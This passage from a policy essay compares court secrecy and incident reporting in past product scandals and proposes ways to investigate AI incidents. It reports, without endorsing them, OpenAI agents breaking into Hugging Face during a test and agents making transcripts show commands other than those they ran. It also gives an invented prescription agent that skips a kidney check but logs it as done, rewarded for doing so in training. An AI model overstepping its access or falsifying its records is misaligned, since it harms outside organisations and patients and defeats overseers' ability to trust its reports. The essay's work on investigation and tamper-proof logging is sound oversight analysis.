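In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres peeled off at speed, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that a group of injury lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed the pattern in 1996. They didn't tell NHTSA, the car safety regulator, because they feared that an investigation might find no defect and so weaken their clients' cases. NHTSA began investigating in May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on the crashes, and Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August. The newspaper counted 190 deaths between 1996 and 2000.

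A warning from the lawyers may not have saved those four years. In 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 tyre failures, and the agency did nothing. After the recall, Congress made manufacturers send NHTSA regular data on injury claims, so the agency wouldn't have to rely on lawyers or insurers to volunteer it. But Reuters' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* found that companies regularly flouted their reporting duties and that regulators' databases were vast and full of mistakes.

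Unlike the Firestone lawyers, the Meltons wanted to talk about what their case had uncovered. Their daughter Brooke, a 29-year-old nurse, died in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Mark Hood, an engineer working for the family, compared her car's ignition switch with a new one he had bought. The two had the same part number, but the new switch was harder to knock out of position. General Motors (GM) had quietly changed the design in 2006 and left the old switches in cars already on the road. When an old switch slipped out of position, the engine cut out and the airbags could fail.

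When the GM engineer responsible for the switch testified under oath in April 2013, the Meltons' lawyer, Lance Cooper, confronted him with the difference. GM settled with the family that September and began the recall in February 2014. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million vehicles, and the defect was linked to 124 deaths.

Nearly eight years passed between the design change and the recall, but the lawsuit's secrecy can explain only the last part of that delay. The parties agreed to a protective order in December 2011, 26 months before the recall, and the engineer was deposed only ten months before the recall. Kevin Vincent, then NHTSA's chief counsel, later said that with the Meltons' evidence "[w]e could have acted sooner", as Engstrom and colleagues recount. But NHTSA had twice considered complaints about the Cobalt's airbags and decided not to investigate, and anyone who suspected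 the switch could have bought a new one and compared it with an old one. The lawsuit got the finding to GM, which could fix the cars, but not to NHTSA, which could have ordered GM to act faster.

### The case for secrecy, and limits on it

Almost nobody wants to abolish protective orders. Discovery can expose a stranger's medical records or a rival's source code, and even reformers accept that courts should protect those. The disagreement is over documents about dangers to the public. Arthur Miller, a law professor who opposed reform, argued in 1991 that nobody had shown that existing practice put public health at significant risk. He also warned that without a promise of confidentiality, companies would fight over every document, making discovery slower and more expensive.

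The second argument has some force even for people who care only about learning from failures. Michael Barr's team might not have got 18 months with Toyota's source code if its members had been free to publish it. Abner Mikva, a former judge who supported reform, told the Senate that limits on secrecy might speed up cases, because a company that couldn't count on a protective order might make a generous offer before discovery began. An early settlement would help the plaintiff and the court, but nobody would find out what was in the files.

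A narrower remedy is to let the parties warn regulators while keeping the documents from everyone else. The first federal bill on the subject, introduced around 1990, would have allowed this for evidence about health and safety. It failed, as did its successors over the next three decades. A similar rule in Georgia would have let the Meltons warn NHTSA.

Several states did pass laws limiting secrecy in lawsuits. Florida forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard, and Texas requires judges to weigh public health and safety before sealing documents. Virginia lets lawyers in injury cases share what they find with lawyers handling similar cases. This saves those lawyers from repeating the work but doesn't inform the public. There is little good evidence on whether these laws have prevented injuries or slowed cases.

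### When a settlement opens the files

Tobacco litigation produced both outcomes. In the early suits, cigarette companies obtained protective orders in almost every case, so each plaintiff's lawyer, often working alone, had to repeat the search for evidence. The states that sued in the 1990s had more bargaining power. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to open their documents to the public, and a national settlement later that year required them to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco now keeps more than 14 million of them in a searchable archive, which historians and health researchers have used in hundreds of studies. Unlike the asbestos letters, which emerged piecemeal from private suits, the tobacco documents came with enough of the surrounding files for researchers to study how the companies made decisions.

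The opioid cases started in much the same way. In 2015 lawyers questioned Richard Sackler, whose family owned the painkiller manufacturer Purdue Pharma, and a protective order kept the recording from the public for years. Reuters' *U.S. congressional panel to probe court secrecy* reports that in 2019 an appeals court criticised the secrecy in nearly 2,000 opioid suits before a federal judge in Cleveland, who then released much more material. The university opened an opioid archive with Johns Hopkins in 2021, and some later settlements required companies to contribute documents.

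Both archives opened after most of the damage had been done. They also depended on plaintiffs who wanted publication enough to bargain for it, and state governments can do that more easily than a bereaved family that needs the money.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

In lawsuits over AI systems, much of the evidence consists of private conversations of people outside the lawsuit. In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. That October, the two sides agreed to end the continuing duty, with some exceptions (*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

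The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI then resisted handing over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports Wang's ruling that removing users' identities, together with a protective order, dealt with the privacy objection. Secrecy therefore helped the publishers get the evidence. The first version arrived in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions. Wang put that at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.

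In their July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the first suit and continuing to delete them after Wang's order. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had not preserved the originals. They also accuse it of concealing search tools for two years. OpenAI's lawyers said in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and Monaco swore in May 2025 that searching a large set of logs for specific content would require a custom system. According to the motion, OpenAI had been running such searches since before the first publisher sued, partly through an internal project called Giraffe.

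OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the *Times* of trying to invade users' privacy as its case weakened (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In its August reply to the court, OpenAI said the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*). It also said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation.

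OpenAI also disputes an older accusation that its engineers destroyed the publishers' search results in 2024. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it says that the *Times* had asked for a change to a machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again. OpenAI also says that the *Times* deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

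Wang said in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her preservation order, which isn't a finding that it hadn't. Outsiders can judge even less about the search tools, because the testimony that both sides are arguing about is redacted. The publishers want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contained substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. This would be a reasonable penalty if OpenAI did destroy the evidence, but the publishers could then win the point without anyone learning how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

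### What confidential reporting systems publish

Confidential reporting systems can be more open than lawsuits about what went wrong, because they mainly hide who was involved. Anyone can read the reports in NASA's database, and NASA sends out warnings years before a lawsuit would usually reach trial. CHIRP, Britain's equivalent for aviation, publishes edited reports in a newsletter, often with a response from the airline or regulator.

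An anonymous account is often enough for a pilot who wants to avoid the same mistake, but it is much less useful to a passenger choosing an airline or a regulator trying to find out whether a company ignored earlier warnings. NASA's reports also seldom include the internal emails or test results that could show whether the company did so.

Other confidential systems publish far less than NASA. American airlines keep the reports from their own programmes private, and companies that let lawyers run a cyberattack investigation may have no written report to publish. When hospitals report to a patient safety organisation, federal law restricts the release of anything that identifies them or their staff. The government publishes national statistics from some of these reports. If a hospital reports a dangerous infusion pump this way, the patient safety organisation can warn its other members, but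 hospitals outside the group may see only the national statistics unless somebody issues a public alert.

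## Designing incident learning for AI

The first laws on AI incidents resemble the hospital arrangement more than NASA's. Developers report to a government office, and everyone else gets little more than statistics. The reports can be so brief that the office may not learn why an incident happened.

### What the laws do with a report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute, which CounselStack reprints, the report covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Developers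 don't have to explain the cause, and they may amend the report if they learn more later but aren't required to.

The state can share these reports with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't demand them. But SB 53's reporting rules don't make the reports privileged or keep them out of court, so an injured person's lawyer could ask the developer for its copy in discovery. Developers therefore have a reason to write as little as the form allows. The state must also produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

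New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. It requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but gives developers only 72 hours to report (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists both deadlines). The office that receives the reports also oversees enforcement. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and private individuals can't sue over violations of it, according to IRMI. This doesn't by itself stop an injured person from bringing an ordinary lawsuit and requesting the report as evidence.

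The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in several laws, and the two states use the same one. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and they did it during a test of their hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

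Companies do use this kind of gap. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had taken the key too. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must do so within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies, and 15 days otherwise. The provider must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it mustn't alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The authorities have to respect confidentiality, but the article doesn't stop courts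 from using a report, so whether they can depends on national law.

Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, by up to 16 months for most of them. Article 73 would then cover little until those rules took effect. A separate article already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

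The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It gives injured people in Europe something closer to American discovery, though it doesn't require companies to report incidents. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form people can understand, which would help with millions of lines of logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Claimants can get evidence and win damages without proving that anyone was negligent. Only individuals can claim, though, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use the directive.

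| Rule | Who must provide information | How fast | Who can read it | Use in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | State officials and agencies they share it with | The reporting rules don't prevent it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The state office, which may pass reports on | The attorney general can enforce the Act; private individuals can't |
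| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Two, ten or 15 days | Authorities with a duty of confidentiality | The article doesn't prevent it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The company an injured person sues | When the court orders it | The parties and the court, which can protect trade secrets | Yes, that is its purpose |

### Near-miss reports from inside the labs

These rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred, so they miss near misses, the events that aviation learns most from. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care may be up to 300 times as common as harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. Automated monitoring can't fully replace such a system. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors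 caught the rest.

A confidential system for AI would let engineers, testers and customers report such events without punishment. The main reason to doubt it is that the aviation model failed to spread to railways. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share details of their models. Most of their staff also have no union, whereas unions help run several of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

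The railway figure covers only companies that chose to take part. A law could protect every employee who reports, whether or not the employer agrees, though it wouldn't make employees trust the system. Who receives the reports also matters, since reports to the aviation programme multiplied when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient. In New York's system, by contrast, one office both receives reports and oversees enforcement.

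A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a confidential reporting channel for developers and the public. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the bill would also override the reporting rules in California and New York, and it leaves out the whistleblower protection in an earlier bill. An engineer could report in confidence but might still lose her job if her employer identified her.

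### Protecting the report but not the facts

Another option is to keep the written analysis of a failure out of court while leaving the logs, messages and code open to discovery. Hospital staff discussed open cases more freely after they gained this kind of protection, and Schwarcz and colleagues want something similar for cyberattacks.

Plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to worry about protected incident reports. A company could put embarrassing facts into a protected report and then claim that the facts are protected too. The law can deal with this by stating that attaching a record to a report doesn't make the record secret. Injured people would also have to pay for their own analysis. That problem is harder to solve, but separate factual reports like the NTSB's would reduce the cost.

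For AI, lawmakers would have to decide how to distinguish facts from analysis. A transcript of an agent's actions is clearly factual. But METR's investigators used other AI agents to read the transcripts and classify what they found. If a company does the same, its lawyers could argue that the resulting spreadsheet is analysis and should be withheld, even though it might be the only practical guide to the evidence. The safest rule would protect people's opinions and interviews but require disclosure of anything a machine recorded at the time, along with an index to it.

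Protection also does little good if prosecutors can get the report. The Office of Rep. Moran describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would have developers file an early report and add to it as they learn more. This suits complicated failures because developers don't have to guess the cause early on. But the bill also lets the government share information with law enforcement "where appropriate". Developers that can't tell when that might happen will probably have their lawyers write the report.

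### Immunity for companies that disclose

The government could go further and bar lawsuits against a company that promptly discloses a failure. A limited precedent is a 2015 federal law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want these protections extended to 2035, but that a stopgap keeps them in place only until 11 December 2026. A company's lawyers are unlikely to rely heavily on protections that may lapse within days.

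That law protects a company only for sharing information. If a company tells the government about a hacker's methods, nobody can sue it for passing them on, but customers can still sue it for losing their data. Immunity for the failure itself would be a much bigger concession. It would remove the person with the strongest reason to check whether the company had disclosed everything, as Virginia's birth-injury fund did when it removed the family's lawyer.

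Supporters could reply that a company should lose its immunity if it hides something. This would work when the missing facts came out some other way, as they did when researchers found posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. But proving that a company has hidden its records usually requires discovery, which immunity would prevent. A narrower immunity might waive fines or punitive damages but still let people sue for compensation.

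Immunity for companies has the weakest support of the designs here. The successful examples in aviation mostly protected individuals, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and didn't excuse their employers from paying for a crash. An engineer who admits a mistake may risk their career, while a large developer can insure itself and will usually have other reasons to disclose, such as customers who want an explanation.

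### An investigator with subpoena power

The NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash is the best example of work by an investigator that could demand records but could not punish anyone. Arnold and Llerena have proposed a similar body for AI. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published a bill in July that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards.

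In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that another bill, supported by both parties, would create a review board for both cybersecurity and AI. An act of Congress would make the board harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, but without subpoena power it would depend just as much on companies' willingness to cooperate.

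A subpoena may not be enough for a thorough inquiry, because it usually produces only documents and testimony. METR published its conditions for such an inquiry on 28 July 2026, the day before its researchers arrived at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers should lead the inquiry or review it in depth. They should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for signs that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Developers could also train versions of the model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR wants to know whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fix would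 address the cause.

All of this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a quicker, narrower inquiry first to establish basic facts. A law based on these conditions would need to make developers keep a copy of any model involved in a serious incident, because investigators can't test a model that no longer runs, and interviews can't replace those tests.

Finding people to do this work may be the hardest part. Many of the engineers who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and outside researchers often depend on those companies for access. Wei and Heim warn that close cooperation with AI developers could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. An AI agency could use developers' engineers the way the NTSB uses manufacturers' engineers, and bring in outside experts to challenge them. With a legal right of access,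 investigators also wouldn't have to worry, as METR does, that a harsh report might keep them from being invited back. Money may be less of an obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes investigating incidents.

Someone would still have to decide which incidents justify forcing companies to admit investigators. One reader of METR's report on OpenAI argued for requiring this when an incident passes a set level of severity. A threshold based on injuries would have excluded the Hugging Face attack. A better threshold would include any case in which agents break into an outside organisation's systems or a developer loses control of many agents at once.

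Until such a body exists, congressional committees may do some of its work. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats have signalled that they plan to investigate AI firms. A committee obtained valuable records from Boeing, but politicians decide which failures committees study, and few committees could run a model thousands of times. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits, a more permanent measure, because they thought companies hadn't been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

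### A database of finished claims

Insurers or courts could also put closed claims involving AI into one database and code each by what failed and why, as anaesthetists did with malpractice claims. This would preserve evidence that usually stays hidden when cases settle.

Delay is a greater problem here than in medicine, because a claim that takes four years to settle will often concern a model that nobody uses any more. The database could still be useful, because developers reuse training methods and safeguards long after they retire a model. Developers might still learn from a case in which an agent ignored a spending limit, for example, if the next agent had the same kind of limit. The database would also overrepresent severe injuries and people who can afford a lawyer. Researchers would need logs of ordinary use for comparison, and only the developers hold those.

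Coding the cases consistently will be difficult. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database holds several classification systems and that nobody has applied any of them to every case. A classification system from before today's language models would put most current incidents under "other". They also ask whether a fault that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. If 500 people sue over the same fault in one model, a simple count of claims would make it look like the most common failure in AI. The database should therefore store the evidence and a detailed account of each case, so that later researchers can reclassify it.

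### Where the comparisons break down

Aviation and medicine are imperfect guides for AI because only a few companies build frontier models. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but an anonymous report about an AI agent that used an unusual tool might identify the developer, and perhaps the team. California's anonymised summary has the same problem. If two companies reported three incidents, the state would have to leave out almost everything useful to keep the companies anonymous. But a government also needs only a handful of firms to cooperate, and it could station inspectors at each of them, which would be impossible with every hospital.

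Outsiders often can't examine the AI model involved in an incident. The engineer who exposed GM's faulty ignition switch bought a new switch and compared it with the old one. Outsiders can't do the same with a model that a company has never released, and public models can change or disappear before a claimant finds an expert. Voluntary reports are therefore less useful for AI than for aviation unless somebody can inspect the model they describe.

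Unlike air-crash investigators, AI investigators can restore a saved model to the moment before it failed and run it a thousand times, changing one instruction or tool each time. A failure that recurs in 300 of 1,000 runs, such as an agent deleting files, is easier to study than a fatal pilot error that happened once. Because models choose their outputs partly at random and the websites an agent used may have changed, replays can show what makes a failure more likely but can't prove what caused the original one. They also require developers to save more than a summary of the incident, including the model, its instructions and the responses it got from other systems. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of current agents may not preserve enough to trace what happened, and that storing users' data creates privacy risks.

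The records may also be false. METR found that OpenAI's agents could make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. A promise of immunity can encourage a frightened employee to tell the truth, but it doesn't correct an agent's log. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), a House bill would have NIST write standards within a year that include tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Such logs would stop an agent from changing an entry afterwards, but they wouldn't help if the entry was false from the start.

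Investigators can catch this by comparing the agent's log with records the agent can't write to, such as those of the server it contacted. Other organisations often hold these records, which is another reason to give investigators legal power to obtain evidence from them as well as from the developer.

### An invented failure on two tracks

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells an AI agent that renews prescriptions for medical clinics. For certain drugs, the agent has to look up the patient's kidney test first. After an update on 1 March, it sometimes skips the lookup when the laboratory's server is slow, but records the lookup as done. It skips about 3,000 lookups a month, and one in 500 of these omissions leads to a dangerous dose.

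The country has a two-track system. A safety agency takes confidential reports and can subpoena records and run models, but it can't punish anyone. Its interviews and analysis stay out of court. Regulators and injured people can separately pursue Larkfield, using the same logs, messages and code. After a serious injury, Larkfield must preserve all of these and a copy of the model. Lawyers who discover a continuing danger may report it to the agency despite any protective order.

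| Date | Safety track | Fault-finding track |
|---|---|---|
| March | A pharmacist reports a dose that was too high. A Larkfield engineer reports lookups that the log shows as taking no time at all | Nobody has been hurt, so nobody sues |
| 5 April | Analysts connect the two reports and warn clinics to check kidney tests by hand | |
| 20 April | A patient at a clinic that ignored the warning goes into hospital, and the agency opens an investigation | The patient's family hires a lawyer |
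| May | The laboratory's records show no trace of the missing lookups. In tests, the agent skips 310 of 1,000 when the server is slow and none when it is fast | |
| August | Investigators find that training rewarded the agent for recording a check, whether or not it had made one. They publish this | The patient has sued, and the two sides are arguing about discovery |
| The following February | Other developers have begun checking their own training for the same mistake | The patient's lawyer receives the logs and Larkfield's internal messages |
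| The following April | The agency warns the clinics that still use the older version | The patient's expert finds the same fault in an older version, which Larkfield had told the agency was safe |
| The following June | | A manager testifies that he knew about the skipped lookups before the launch and postponed the repair |

The safety track is much faster. Without the confidential reports and the investigation, the first detailed evidence would have come from the lawsuit in February, ten months after the April warning. Six dangerous prescriptions a month would add up to about 60 over that time. The warning would prevent fewer than 60 injuries, because pharmacists would probably catch some of these prescriptions and some clinics would ignore the warning.

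The lawsuit still corrects an important mistake. The agency accepted Larkfield's assurance about the older version, much as NASA accepted what Toyota told it about the processor's memory. The patient's expert had a reason to doubt that assurance, because an older fault would strengthen the case against Larkfield. The agency could have tested the older version itself, and a good agency might have. The lawsuit also reveals what the manager knew, but that matters more for deciding whether Larkfield should pay than for repairing the agent. Finding that Larkfield let one manager postpone a safety repair would be more useful for prevention, and the agency could learn that without asking whether he had been negligent.

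The patient's lawyer never sees the engineer's report but still gets the strange log entries. The lawyer can't use the manager's interview with the agency either, but can question him under oath about the same events. The manager may therefore be guarded with the investigators too, though less than he would be if the interview weren't protected.

The early warning depends on both March reports. If the engineer hadn't trusted the promise of confidentiality enough to report, the pharmacist's report might have looked like an isolated error, and the investigation would have begun only after the patient was in hospital. None of the reporting laws in California, New York or the EU would have required Larkfield to report what its engineer saw in March, because nobody had yet been hurt and a skipped kidney test does little to suggest a catastrophe.
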